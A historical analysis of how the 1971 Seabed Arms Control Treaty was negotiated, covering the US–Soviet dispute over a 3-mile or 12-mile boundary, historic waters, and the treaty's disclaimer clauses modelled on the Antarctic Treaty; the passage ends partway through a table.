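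This is a strong argument, and it does not depend on the Soviet preference for a total ban, because a treaty limited to nuclear weapons would have had the same gap. Some members of the Ad Hoc Committee had made a similar point in Rio. Others had replied that territorial waters were no clearer as a limit, because their width varied from state to state.

The argument also gave the superpowers a better reason to choose Geneva than their wish for control. The Ad Hoc Committee's mandate covered the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and some delegations doubted that it should even discuss a coastal state's right to use its own shelf for military purposes. It could not easily write a ban that began a few miles from shore, but the Geneva committee had no such restriction.

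Kaplan drew a related conclusion from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes but prohibits only weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. He suggested that states might treat the seabed in the same way, allowing only peaceful use in the international area and banning offensive weapons in a larger area around it. Negotiators could then set the boundary of the weapons ban without first settling who owned which parts of the seabed. But Kaplan told the same meeting that failure to secure either peaceful use or shared benefits could jeopardize progress on the other.

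### Resolution 2467 A

Mendelevich wanted the Assembly to write the territorial-waters limit into the resolution that would create the standing Seabed Committee. The UN General Assembly did not do so. Part A of Resolution 2467, adopted on 21 December 1968, deals with peaceful purposes separately from the new committee's four main subjects. In paragraph 3 the Assembly calls on the committee "to study further" the reservation of the seabed for peaceful purposes, subject to three qualifications:

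- The study must stay "within the context of the title of the item", which points back to the area beyond national jurisdiction.
- The committee must do it while "taking into account the studies and international negotiations being undertaken" on disarmament.
- The study is "without prejudice to the limits which may be agreed upon in this respect", so it would not bind anyone who later drew a boundary for a weapons ban.

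Paragraph 4 allows the Seabed Committee to make recommendations on this subject as well as on the others. The committee could therefore still discuss weapons and advise the Assembly about them, but the Assembly had told it to take account of negotiations that other governments were conducting elsewhere.

The superpowers had put the military questions on the Geneva committee's agenda four months before Resolution 2467, and the Assembly left them there. According to *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, a short history of the negotiations, the questions went to Geneva when the Seabed Committee became permanent, but the resolution neither sends them to the Geneva committee nor mentions it.

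The United States voted for part A. The Soviet Union abstained, perhaps because the final text left the limits open, whereas Mendelevich had called in his speech for a definite ban beyond territorial waters "from the very outset".

### The case for keeping the item whole

Several members of the Ad Hoc Committee, whom the United Nations report does not name, had opposed giving the military questions to Geneva alone. They considered Malta's item "one and indivisible" and argued that effective action would be harder if the Assembly divided the item among different bodies.

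They also denied that this was primarily a disarmament question. The deep seabed held no known weapons to remove, so the task was to keep military activity out, and they saw no reason why a disarmament committee should have a special claim to it. The Geneva committee also already had a heavy programme. Some delegations also objected on constitutional grounds that the committee was only a negotiating body, which could examine seabed weapons as part of its wider disarmament work but had no exclusive right to the subject.

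Their alternative reversed the roles, so that the Geneva committee would study the disarmament aspects and advise, and the new standing committee in New York would take any further action. Others accepted sending the subject to Geneva but wanted the Assembly to give the committee there a specific mandate and supervise its work. There was also a demand that all nations be kept informed at every stage, whichever body took up the subject.

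Some delegates made the connection in economic terms. Lacheraf of Algeria told the United Nations First Committee in November that he was surprised that a project with such peaceful aims did not treat disarmament as "a necessary first step". He expected poor countries to gain from the seabed only if peace came first.

Supporters of the claim that the item was indivisible did not explain, at least in the committee's report, which part would fail without the other, and this weakens the claim. Malta's argument about inspection would have helped them. They also had a reason they did not put forward, which was that developing countries had a majority in New York but little control in Geneva. That majority wanted a share of the minerals, and if one body handled both subjects, it could withhold support for the weapons agreement the superpowers wanted until it got something on minerals. Separating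 the subjects made this exchange much harder to arrange.

### Why Washington preferred Geneva

American officials wrote frankly in 1969 about control of the forum. The study that Smith sent to Kissinger records that the United States had "worked in the UN to transfer arms control aspects of seabed questions" to Geneva. It also warns that if the United States then had nothing to propose, other countries would go on debating the matter and the Seabed Committee might "seize control of the issue under conditions less favorable to the US". A quarrel over weapons in New York could also prevent agreement on other American aims, such as legal principles for the seabed. Both committees were due to begin work in March 1969, so the danger seemed immediate.

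The same concern came up a month later, in April, when *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written by two members of the National Security Council staff, briefed Kissinger on whether to submit an American draft treaty. It reported general agreement that if the government decided to submit one, it should do so as soon as it had consulted its allies. This would strengthen its position in Geneva and "keep the UN Seabeds Committee from taking over the issue".

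They may have overestimated the danger from the committee itself. Clift pointed out in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal that the Ad Hoc Committee had agreed to decide by consensus, so it could not have adopted the Soviet proposal over American objections. But the consensus rule was not secure, as Kaplan noted in November 1968 that a number of delegations opposed it for the new standing committee. And a majority in the First Committee or the Assembly might well have declared all military use of the seabed unlawful.

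Washington also valued Geneva's distance from the Assembly. In September 1969 the State Department sent its NATO mission points for persuading the allies to accept a new draft. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) describes the Geneva committee as a place to work out arms control "relatively free from extraneous political pressures" at the Assembly. The department was suggesting that Moscow's latest offer could be a sign of support for Geneva, but the word "extraneous" was its own, and it evidently thought the allies would agree with that description.

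The co-chairmen had already used Geneva in this way in 1967, while drafting the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Geneva committee normally attached its members' papers to its annual report to the Assembly. That December, according to ACDA, the co-chairmen left the papers out to prevent a premature debate in New York. Many delegations already resented being kept in Geneva without any real negotiating to do.

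The seabed also gave the Geneva committee a new subject, which it needed once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was complete. The leading alternatives were a ban on all nuclear tests and a halt to the production of material for nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs objected to both, and the Soviets had long rejected the halt in production. Smith told Kissinger on 12 March 1969 that the seabed was the only item on the committee's agenda that "appears to be negotiable". The study he had forwarded listed as an advantage that seabed talks could reduce the pressure for a test ban, but it predicted that the talks would not satisfy India, Brazil or Sweden.

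Stevenson, the State Department's Legal Adviser, made the clearest case for separation as a bargaining method. He wanted seabed arms control kept apart from the four other ocean subjects on his list, and wrote that combining all five in one big conference "would dissipate our bargaining strengths". He did not explain why, but his reasoning is easy to infer. The United States wanted something from other countries on each subject, above all free passage through straits. In a single conference, a group of states could demand concessions on fishing or minerals in return for support on weapons or straits, and the majority would have more to trade than in any separate forum.

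Stevenson did not oppose all linkage between issues. The United States linked subjects when doing so gained votes, as in its package on the territorial sea, straits and fishing, and separated them when linkage would require concessions. Stevenson also thought the subjects would be easier to keep apart "if we make steady progress in each forum". A deadlock over weapons in Geneva would have given other governments a reason to bring the matter back to New York.

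### Why Moscow went along

The evidence on Soviet motives is thinner, consisting of public speeches and American guesses. The State Department suggested in its telegram to NATO that Moscow wanted to show its support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI of that treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, and countries without nuclear weapons were asking what the superpowers had done to meet that commitment. A seabed treaty would be a concrete answer that did not require either superpower to give up any weapon it had.

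Geography probably contributed to the move as well. The draft memorandum that Nitze circulated in June 1968 recorded that the American agencies agreed seabed weapons were more attractive to the United States than to the Soviet Union. A ban on all military uses of the seabed would have suited Moscow even better than a ban on weapons, because it would also have removed the American devices that tracked Soviet submarines. In New York the proposal won sympathy from countries that wanted full demilitarization, without any loss to Soviet forces. But it had no prospect of becoming a treaty without American consent, which the Soviet Union could most easily negotiate in the Geneva committee that it co-chaired with the United States.

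Moscow also showed little interest in the other half of Malta's proposal. At Rio, Sisco found the Soviet bloc "unexpectedly rigid" in refusing to endorse any legal principles for the seabed, while Western countries were offering some. Sending the weapons question to Geneva let the Soviet Union pursue arms control, the subject it cared about, without committing itself on seabed ownership or revenue.

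### The opening drafts of 1969

The Soviet Union tabled its draft treaty on 18 March 1969, the day the Geneva session opened. The *U.S.S.R. Proposal On Prohibiting Use Of Seabed and Ocean Floor* (1969) would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles and allowed inspection of installations there. In the CCD that autumn, the Soviet delegate Roshchin presented it as an elaboration of the principle that states should use the seabed exclusively for peaceful purposes. The American draft of 22 May prohibited only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The American delegate told the ENDC that this would remove the major threat to peaceful use, keep verification manageable and respect the security interests of coastal states. Before the draft went to Geneva, ACDA had wanted it to cover all nuclear weapons on the seabed, begin at 12 miles and provide formally for inspection.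 The Joint Chiefs, who would have preferred no treaty, held out for a ban on "fixed" weapons only, a 3-mile line and no inspection clause. The draft included the word "fixed" and the 3-mile line, with a right to observe in place of inspection.

On 19 August the Soviet Union gave up the complete ban and offered a treaty limited to weapons of mass destruction, on condition that the United States accepted a 12-mile limit. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969), ACDA director Smith urged a quick reply because the Soviets had surrendered "a strong propaganda advantage" and might take it back if Washington delayed. He also wrote that the Geneva committee needed a success, because a body with "limited membership and US/Soviet control" might face a challenge from the "impatient and excluded majority" in the United Nations. He wanted a joint draft ready for that autumn's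 General Assembly, and the co-chairmen submitted one about five weeks later.

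## Why did a 12-mile line in the weapons treaty worry the law-of-the-sea negotiators?

Both superpowers wanted the weapons ban to exempt a belt of seabed along every coast, so the negotiators in Geneva had to choose how wide the belt would be. The two obvious choices were 3 miles, which the United States claimed as the width of its territorial sea, and 12 miles, which the Soviet Union claimed. Each choice therefore suited one superpower better than the other.

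| | Ban begins at 3 miles | Ban begins at 12 miles |
|---|---|---|
| State claiming 3 miles (United States) | The line matches its territorial sea | The exempt belt includes 9 miles of what it considers high seas |
| State claiming 12 miles (Soviet Union) | The ban covers 9 miles of what it considers its own territory | The line matches its territorial sea |

The Soviet side had the more direct objection, which was that a state accepting a ban inside its own territorial sea must give up weapons there and let foreigners check that it has. On 29 July 1969, Lahoda of Czechoslovakia called territorial waters "component parts of sovereign territories" and said the treaty should respect them, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Twenty-Third Meeting* (1969). A state that claims only 3 miles loses no territory by exempting 12.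 The American objection concerned a different negotiation, in which the United States hoped to trade its consent to a 12-mile territorial sea for free passage through straits.

### The US–Soviet straits project

In 1966 and 1967 the Soviet government wrote to about 60 other governments about a new conference to make 12 miles the maximum width of the territorial sea. According to a lecture by one of the American negotiators, published by Washington Sea Grant (1985), Moscow had favoured 12 miles at the 1960 conference because it was the widest limit that could win broad support. By 1966 so many states had claimed more that 12 miles was the narrowest limit that had any chance of acceptance. The Soviet Union had meanwhile built up its naval, merchant and fishing fleets and wanted to stop other countries from closing off more of the sea.

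Some Soviet officials privately told the Americans that their country would have done better to support the US compromise of 1960, which combined a 6-mile territorial sea with a further 6-mile fishing zone.

The Soviet approach led to a six-month study in Washington. The Department of Defense concluded that it could tolerate a 12-mile limit if a widely accepted treaty also protected passage through straits. The State Department and the Bureau of Commercial Fisheries thought such a treaty would also have to protect coastal states' fishing interests. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Three Mile Limit* (1967) proposed a similar exchange, in which the United States would give up the 3-mile limit it had kept to since 1793 "in return for international agreement on free passage" through and over straits.

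The two delegations quickly agreed on a 12-mile limit and a corridor of high seas through straits, but found it harder to agree on fishing. The American experts accepted 12 miles almost entirely to stop wider claims, while many Soviet officials also liked the limit for their own coast.

The Pentagon supported the project on condition that the State Department's United Nations specialists have no control over the talks and that the government deal with arms control separately. It distrusted the specialists, some of whom hoped to use Malta's initiative to build new international institutions. It also worried that a badly prepared conference might discredit the existing law without replacing it, which would encourage more countries to extend their claims.

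### Why the Joint Chiefs wanted 3 miles

ACDA proposed a 12-mile line to the Committee of Principals in May 1968, according to the minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their case against it on 22 April 1969, before the National Security Council discussed an American draft treaty. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, forwarded their paper to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird with the Pentagon's endorsement.

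The Chiefs still opposed any treaty. If the president decided to propose one anyway, they wanted a 3-mile line because it matched the public American position on the territorial sea. They thought it premature to discuss 12 miles in arms control talks before settling passage through straits. Discussing it that early, they wrote, would "extend implicit recognition to the validity of the 12-mile territorial sea" without securing a right to sail through and fly over straits.

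This concern about recognition came from how customary international law develops. A rule becomes binding when enough states act on it and accept it as law, though a state that consistently objects may avoid being bound. The United States relied on its objections, but Osgood told Kissinger in June 1969 that the country had only protested 12-mile claims on paper and never physically contested them. Because so little practice supported the American position, language in another treaty could weaken it. Osgood thought that losing free passage could eventually leave American aircraft needing Spain's permission to reach the Mediterranean if land routes were closed.

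The Chiefs also worried that a 12-mile line would weaken the U.S. bargaining position. Governments that had seen the draft articles knew that the United States would accept 12 miles on the right terms, but it was withholding unconditional acceptance. If it agreed to a 12-mile line in Geneva, other governments might treat the point as settled and feel less need to offer free passage in return. In a July memorandum, Osgood called the 3-mile position "our bargaining lever" on straits.

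The Chiefs were willing to reconsider the line once the territorial-sea negotiations had ended satisfactorily. Ware advised Laird to mention this at the National Security Council meeting because it would probably win support for starting at 3 miles. He reminded Laird that the straits negotiations were "very important" to the Department of Defense.

This argument is hard to separate from the Chiefs' wish to avoid a treaty altogether. They admitted that a 3-mile line would be "extremely difficult to negotiate" and said it would test how much the Soviets wanted an agreement. A proposal likely to fail suited opponents of the treaty. It was also an odd proposal for them to make, because a ban starting at 3 miles covers more seabed than one starting at 12. But their concern about straits was probably sincere. Osgood shared it, although he was advising Kissinger on coordinating the negotiations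 and was not trying to block the weapons treaty.

### The draft of 22 May

Keeny and Halperin told Kissinger in April that none of the points in dispute between ACDA and the Chiefs, including the width of the belt, was of overriding importance. They expected the United States to compromise no matter which position it started from. The State Department supported a treaty and did not think a 12-mile belt would damage the other negotiations. The administration nevertheless chose 3 miles for the draft it presented on 22 May.

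In *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), sent nine days before the draft was tabled, the State Department told American diplomats to explain that a 3-mile belt left enough room for research and development while extending the ban to as much seabed as practical. They were also to describe the draft as an initial position that Washington might modify. The boundary would apply "for purpose of this treaty only", and a disclaimer clause modelled on one in the Antarctic Treaty would prevent any legal effect on questions such as the width of the territorial sea.

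The disclaimer weakened the Chiefs' argument, because if such a clause could keep a 3-mile boundary from affecting the law of the sea, it should do the same for a 12-mile boundary. The Chiefs needed some reason to think that other governments would ignore the disclaimer.

Osgood had given such a reason when discussing the fishing dispute with Peru. The State Department was considering a practical arrangement that would let American tuna boats keep fishing off Peru without settling its 200-mile claim. Osgood doubted that any disclaimer would help, because the United States would concede that the water was not high seas by negotiating terms for its use.

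This objection applies only partly to the weapons treaty. An American boat that fished on terms agreed with Peru would be treating those waters as under Peru's authority. A treaty that exempted a belt from a weapons ban did not require anyone to ask the coastal state's permission to use the sea there. Governments could still cite the 12-mile figure as evidence of American acceptance, but only by ignoring the clause and the figure's purpose.

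### Stevenson's case for 12 miles

Stevenson, the State Department's Legal Adviser, argued that refusing 12 miles would damage the straits project more than accepting it would. In *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, he gave Secretary of State William Rogers several reasons besides his own wish to keep the ocean negotiations separate.

Britain, Japan, France and West Germany also claimed 3-mile territorial seas and had similar interests in free passage, but they were willing to accept 12 miles in the weapons treaty, so they would regard an American refusal as unreasonable, or as "a subterfuge to scuttle an arms control agreement". Stevenson may not have had the Joint Chiefs in mind, but other governments could easily have drawn that conclusion from the Chiefs' memorandum.

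Stevenson also thought the legal risk was small. The United States held that customary law did not permit territorial seas wider than 3 miles as long as the states most concerned rejected a wider rule. He believed the International Court of Justice had recently supported this reasoning. The United States had already accepted a 12-mile contiguous zone and a 12-mile fishing zone without accepting a 12-mile territorial sea, so he saw no reason a 12-mile weapons line should be different. His condition was that the United States and the other maritime countries concerned reaffirm their position on the territorial sea.

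Two existing 12-mile zones already showed that a state could use that distance for a limited purpose. This is the best answer to the Chiefs, whose memorandum did not discuss the existing zones.

Stevenson also argued that other governments would not agree to the 3-mile line. If Washington made an arms agreement conditional on support for its law-of-the-sea articles, he thought, countries that wanted the agreement would probably become less willing to support the articles. He warned that an open quarrel with Moscow over the weapons line could endanger US-Soviet cooperation on straits.

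Under the Chiefs' proposal, the United States would have withheld a 12-mile weapons line until it was satisfied on straits. Stevenson expected linking the two issues to lose votes.

### The August and September bargain

On 1 July Laird complained to Kissinger that the government was paying too little attention to defence needs in its ocean negotiations. He asked for a National Security Study Memorandum, a formal interagency study ordered by the White House, to set priorities among those negotiations. According to the State Department's summaries, Rogers objected to giving priority to the law of the sea and wanted the existing negotiations to continue unchanged.

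Osgood advised Kissinger against a formal study. He considered the conflict between the weapons treaty and the straits project "more tactical than substantive", because Defense and State wanted the same result and disagreed only about when to concede 12 miles. Kissinger took his advice and on 12 July asked the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from the departments, to coordinate the positions.

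The committee had not settled the matter when the Soviet Union offered on 19 August to give up complete demilitarization in exchange for a 12-mile line. The offer soon leaked, and on 26 August NZPA-Reuter's *Seabed Weapons Treaty Hopes* reported from Geneva that the American delegation had confirmed it was discussing a compromise and that a Soviet spokesman had declined to comment.

The proposed exchange favoured the United States, which would keep its submarine-tracking devices and its freedom to use conventional weapons on the seabed. In return, it would accept a 12-mile line, which ACDA had wanted from the start and most US allies preferred. Soviet officials had also worked with Americans on a 12-mile territorial sea for more than a year, so they had reason to think Washington could accept that distance.

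In his talking points of 3 September, Smith acknowledged the Pentagon's fear that dropping the 3-mile line would weaken the American position on straits. He answered that the weapons line had a special arms control purpose and that both countries' drafts contained "sweeping disclaimer provisions". He also pointed to a Soviet note of 28 August proposing further cooperation towards a law-of-the-sea convention. Smith thought a rigid defence of 3 miles might slow that work. He wanted Defense, State and ACDA to settle the issue directly, as the quickest way to carry out Kissinger's request.

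About a week later, on 11 September, the State Department sent its NATO mission a new draft that accepted 12 miles. Stevenson and Laird's deputy, David Packard, had cleared the telegram in draft, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. The department told the allies that it had worded the new articles to protect their common objectives in the coming law-of-the-sea negotiations.

The change created a new problem for countries with narrow territorial seas. If a treaty exempted the first 12 miles off every coast from the ban, a foreign state could put a nuclear weapon 4 miles from an American beach, on seabed that the United States did not claim as its territory. The September draft added a paragraph to address the gap between the territorial limit and the 12-mile line. American delegate James Leonard did not mention such a paragraph when he presented the joint draft in October,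 but the finished treaty prohibits other states from placing nuclear weapons in that gap.

The wording of the joint draft helped separate the weapons line from the territorial sea. The co-chairmen placed the boundary at the outer edge of the 12-mile contiguous zone allowed by the 1958 convention. This let them use the Soviet Union's 12-mile figure while referring to a zone that the United States already accepted and regarded as high seas.

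Leonard explained the choice on 7 October, in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969). He said that an arms control agreement could not settle complex law-of-the-sea questions, and that the negotiators would run a severe risk of getting bogged down if they tried. He preferred to base the line on existing law and leave national claims alone.

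The superpowers agreed on where the ban should begin, but Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, gave a different reason for the line. He told the meeting that 12 miles took into account that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters within that distance. This was close to the association the Chiefs had feared, although he also pointed out that nothing in the draft would support or prejudice any state's claims.

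### The quarrel over historic waters

The 12 miles run from the baseline, so where the ban begins also depends on where a state draws that line. If the baseline follows the shore around the inside of a large gulf, the ban may cover most of the gulf. If the state draws the baseline across the mouth, everything behind it becomes internal waters and the 12 miles begin on the seaward side.

The Soviet Union had much to gain from the second method. The CIA's *Territorial Waters in the Arctic* describes "quasi-official" Soviet claims to the Kara, Laptev and East Siberian Seas in the Arctic and to the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. Soviet authorities cited history and geography to claim these as closed seas or internal waters. The United States rejected the claims but seldom operated openly in these seas.

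In their April memorandum, the Joint Chiefs wanted the treaty to measure its belt from a line that followed the curves of the coast. They warned that otherwise the Soviet Union might deploy weapons in places such as the Sea of Okhotsk while the United States could not use comparable areas. Their position was stronger here than on the 3-mile line, because the exempted areas could be enormous and the advantage would go mainly to the Soviet Union.

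The State Department agreed the obligations had to be balanced. In May it was prepared to use the baselines of the 1958 convention if the two sides could agree on how to treat marginal seas such as the White Sea, which the Soviet Union claimed as internal waters. By September the Soviets had offered no satisfactory answer, and American officials believed the Soviet wording would exempt extensive waters along almost the entire Soviet coast. The American counter-draft therefore measured the belt from the low-water line everywhere, which would have brought the large disputed seas under the treaty regardless of who claimed them.

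The joint draft of October omitted the American rule and measured the belt in accordance with the 1958 convention "and with international law". This left the dispute open, because the convention exempts "historic" bays from its ordinary rules without defining them, and the two governments disagreed about how international law applied to Soviet claims. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* listed the East Siberian Sea, the Gulf of Riga, the Sea of Okhotsk, and parts of the White Sea and the Black Sea among the areas whose status remained unresolved.

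The Sea of Okhotsk is the clearest example of the practical consequence. If it was Soviet internal waters, Moscow could place a nuclear missile on its floor without breaking the treaty. On the American view, the same missile would be a violation if it was more than 12 miles from the coast. The two sides would also disagree about whether American ships had a right to go there and check.

The contiguous zone let the negotiators agree on 12 miles without settling the width of the territorial sea, but they had no comparable formula for historic waters. A text that expressly covered the Sea of Okhotsk would have contradicted the Soviet claim, and one that expressly exempted it would have supported the claim.

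The same dispute threatened the straits project, so the two governments did not discuss it. The American negotiator recalled in the Washington Sea Grant lecture that each side knew the other's view of the passages along the Soviet Arctic coast. Washington considered them international straits and Moscow did not. While the two governments were promoting free transit elsewhere, the Soviets turned back a US Coast Guard cutter in the Vilkitsky Straits.

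### How separate were the two negotiations?

The separation was much more complete in Geneva and New York than in Washington. Diplomats could discuss weapons in one forum and the territorial sea in another, but the same departments had to approve both positions. The Pentagon had supported the straits project on condition that arms control remain separate, but when the weapons negotiators were about to accept 12 miles, Laird asked for all the ocean negotiations to be considered together.

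The connection was also narrower than Malta's original argument implied. The Chiefs objected to the 12-mile line because of straits and military access, and did not argue that it would affect who owned the deep seabed or how mining revenue was distributed. A weapons ban needed a boundary near the coast, so it overlapped with the dispute about territorial seas, but it could operate without agreement on who should profit from minerals much further out.

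Later events do not support the Chiefs' fear that the United States would lose its chance of free passage if it conceded 12 miles in the weapons treaty. By the end of 1975 the law-of-the-sea conference had a basic negotiating text that generally satisfied both superpowers on the maritime questions they had first taken up together, including the 12-mile limit and straits. Washington might have got better terms by holding out, though the spread of 12-mile claims was weakening its position anyway. But refusing a 12-mile weapons line until that text appeared would have delayed the seabed treaty another six years over a boundary that both governments were already prepared to accept.

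## What do the treaty's disclaimer clauses say, and how do they work?

Two provisions keep the treaty's 12-mile line out of the dispute over territorial seas. Article II takes the line from the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone, but uses it only to set where the weapons ban begins. Article IV, the disclaimer clause, bars anyone from interpreting the treaty as helping or harming a party's position on maritime claims. Without this clause, governments could cite the line as evidence of how far a coastal state's authority extends.

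### Article I: what the ban covers and whom it exempts

Under Article I, paragraph 1 (NTI, *Seabed Treaty*, 1971), parties may not "emplant or emplace" weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor or in the subsoil beyond the seabed zone. The American draft of May 1969 had applied only to "fixed" weapons. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, Washington was prepared by September to drop that word if the negotiating record showed that a submarine counted as a ship even at anchor or resting on the bottom. Leonard put this on record when presenting the joint draft on 7 October. American diplomats could add, if anyone asked, that a vehicle able to move only in contact with the seabed did not count as a submersible. On this reading, the ban covers the crawling vehicle that General Wheeler had listed among the Pentagon's options, but not a missile submarine that stops on the ocean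 floor.

The ban on structures covers only those "specifically designed" for such weapons, so it leaves out mining rigs and research stations. Leonard told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that a launcher designed for nuclear weapons would be illegal even if it could also fire conventional ones. But Treves (1980) pointed out in *Military Installations, Structures, and Devices on the Seabed* that such a launcher is hard to distinguish from a conventional one that can also fire nuclear weapons.

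Paragraph 2 extends the ban into the 12-mile zone, but exempts the coastal state and the seabed beneath its territorial waters. In practice, the exception for territorial waters lets an ally place weapons there with the coastal state's permission. The coastal state is sovereign over that seabed and can refuse any foreign power. Leonard told the First Committee in November 1970 that the aim was to "leave unaffected the sovereign authority and control of the coastal State". The State Department had wanted to keep the option of allied deployment for NATO from the start, and in May 1969 it authorised its diplomats to confirm the point if other governments raised it.

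If a country's territorial sea is narrower than 12 miles, only the coastal state is exempt in the belt between the territorial sea's outer edge and the 12-mile line. Several lawyers concluded that the coastal state could not invite an ally to place weapons in that belt. Treves accepted this only by assuming that a coastal state has no power to authorise military use of its continental shelf, which was also unsettled. The wording favours the stricter view, since paragraph 2 exempts the coastal state and does not mention states acting with its permission.

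### Article II: a line for one purpose

Article II sets the outer edge of the seabed zone "For the purpose of this Treaty", so the boundary applies only to the weapons ban. The article makes this edge "coterminous with the twelve-mile outer limit" of the contiguous zone in part II of the 1958 Convention. The two zones end in the same place, but the contiguous zone gives a coastal state policing powers, while the seabed zone only determines where the weapons ban applies and to whom.

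The October 1969 draft separated seabed arms control from the law of the sea less clearly. Its ban began beyond the "maximum contiguous zone" of the 1958 Convention, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (1975). A country that claimed a wider territorial sea, or had never joined the Convention, would have had to sign a ban written in terms it did not accept.

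The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* contains the revised draft that the Soviet co-chairman gave the Americans on 13 April 1970. The draft replaced the contiguous zone in Article I with a "seabed zone", a term with no established meaning in the law of the sea. It moved the reference to the Convention into Article II and stated the figure of 12 miles, which the October text had given only by reference to the Convention. Article II uses the words "contiguous zone" only in the Convention's title.

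The parties needed to know where to start measuring as well as how far to measure. Article II therefore adopts the Convention's baseline rules, which allow straight lines along deeply indented coasts and across the mouths of some bays. It adds that parties must measure "in accordance with international law".

The borrowed 12-mile line lets governments apply the ban without settling how far each country's territorial waters extend, which a disclaimer alone could not have done. If the ban had begun at the edge of those waters, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1968, governments would have had to agree on how much of the sea belonged to Ecuador before deciding whether a weapon 20 miles off its coast broke the treaty. With the 12-mile line, they can agree that the weapon is illegal even if they disagree about whether the water above it belongs to Ecuador.

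### Article IV: protecting claims and refusals

Article IV governs how the treaty is interpreted and does not exempt anyone from the ban. Leonard told the committee on 16 October 1969 that the draft would leave existing rights unchanged except where parties accepted its new prohibitions. A country with a 200-mile claim therefore cannot cite Article IV to justify placing a nuclear weapon 50 miles from shore.

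Under the clause, the treaty cannot be read as "supporting or prejudicing" a party's position. A country that claims 12 miles therefore cannot present the treaty as approval of its claim, and other governments cannot argue that a country with a 200-mile claim gave up everything beyond 12 miles by signing. Because the clause refers to a party's "position", it protects what a government maintains, whether or not it is legally correct, so nobody has to decide if a claim is valid before applying the clause.

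The clause covers claims that a party "may assert", which includes claims it has not yet made. It also protects each party's "recognition or non-recognition" of the claims of "any other State". This was the protection the United States needed most, because its position consisted largely of refusing to recognise other countries' claims. Because "any other State" includes countries outside the treaty, the United States could join without weakening its objections to their claims.

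The clause applies to claims over coastal waters and over "the sea-bed and the ocean floor". Since it sets no outer limit, it should also cover arguments about the deep seabed. A government that considers the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind refuses to recognise any national claim there. Article IV protects that position, as well as the position of a government that rejects the principle. The preamble mentions only "the common interest of mankind" in exploring and using the seabed for peaceful purposes, which is much weaker than Malta's proposal for common heritage.

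### The Antarctic model

Fisher, the American delegate, introduced the disclaimer in Geneva on 22 May 1969 as paragraph 3 of Article II in the US draft. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969), he explained that nearly every member who had spoken on the subject wanted the ban to cover as much seabed as practical and its boundary to be kept separate from territorial claims. Fisher argued that with the disclaimer separating the two questions, the treaty could use a 3-mile line, which would bring about 2 million square miles more under the ban than a 12-mile line.

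The 3-mile line would also have allowed a simpler treaty. Fisher believed that no country claimed a territorial sea narrower than 3 miles, so there would be no belt between territorial waters and the start of the ban. The later change to 12 miles created the belt that paragraph 2 of Article I covers.

The American drafters took the idea for the disclaimer from Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. Under Article IV, joining the treaty does not require a party to give up a claim or a basis for one, or weaken its refusal to recognise the claims of others. This let all twelve accept a ban on military activity in Antarctica without agreeing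 on who owned it.

The Antarctic clause also has a second paragraph that the seabed negotiators did not copy:

| | Antarctic Treaty, Article IV | Seabed Arms Control Treaty, Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made before the treaty | Protected | Protected |
| Refusal to recognise claims | Protected | Protected |
| New or larger claims | Forbidden while the treaty is in force | Allowed |
| Activities during the treaty | Cannot create, support or weaken a claim to sovereignty | No rule |

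The Antarctic Treaty therefore freezes the dispute over claims, while the Seabed Arms Control Treaty lets states continue theirs elsewhere. A freeze at sea would have stopped Latin American governments from extending their claims, which would have pleased both superpowers. But it would also have blocked the superpowers' own plan for a 12-mile territorial sea, which required the United States and every other country with a 3-mile limit to enlarge its claim. Coastal states that wanted wider claims would have had a strong reason not to join. A freeze would also have been a decision about the law of the sea, which the negotiators were trying to avoid.

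The Antarctic Treaty also has a boundary that is easier for its parties to find. It applies south of 60 degrees south latitude, a line that does not depend on any country's coast. The seabed treaty's boundary is measured from each country's baseline, so a dispute about baselines can still affect it.

### Leonard's explanation of October 1969

By the time the co-chairmen presented their joint draft, the disclaimer had become paragraph 2 of Article II, next to the rule for measuring the line. It covered claims to coastal waters and the seabed, and it protected a state's position whether or not it recognized another state's claims.

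On 7 October, Leonard warned that "extraneous" law-of-the-sea questions about national jurisdiction and the exploitation of marine resources might make a practical arms control measure impossible. He also expected more countries to accept a treaty based "squarely on existing international law".

The part of his argument about bargaining is persuasive. Two law-of-the-sea conferences had already failed to settle the width of the territorial sea, so a disarmament committee was unlikely to do better in a few months, especially since many of the countries with the strongest claims were not members. The disclaimer made their absence matter less because it left their claims untouched.

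Leonard's claim about existing law was weaker. He said there was wide agreement on the basic principles of the law of the sea, particularly as stated in the 1958 conventions. But a majority of countries had not joined the convention he was using, as some members of the UN Seabed Committee pointed out the following month in the UN General Assembly's *Addendum to the Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1970). Agreement on the law was less important to his case than having an existing line to use.

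### What the negotiators added in April 1970

In the April 1970 draft, the disclaimer became a separate and longer Article IV. Its position in October could have suggested that it qualified only the measuring rule beside it. As a separate article, it more clearly applied to the whole treaty, including the provisions on inspection. The negotiators also added several phrases to the October wording:

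| Added words | What they protect |
|---|---|
| "existing international conventions", including the 1958 Convention | A country outside the Convention does not endorse it by accepting Article II, and a country inside keeps its own interpretation of it |
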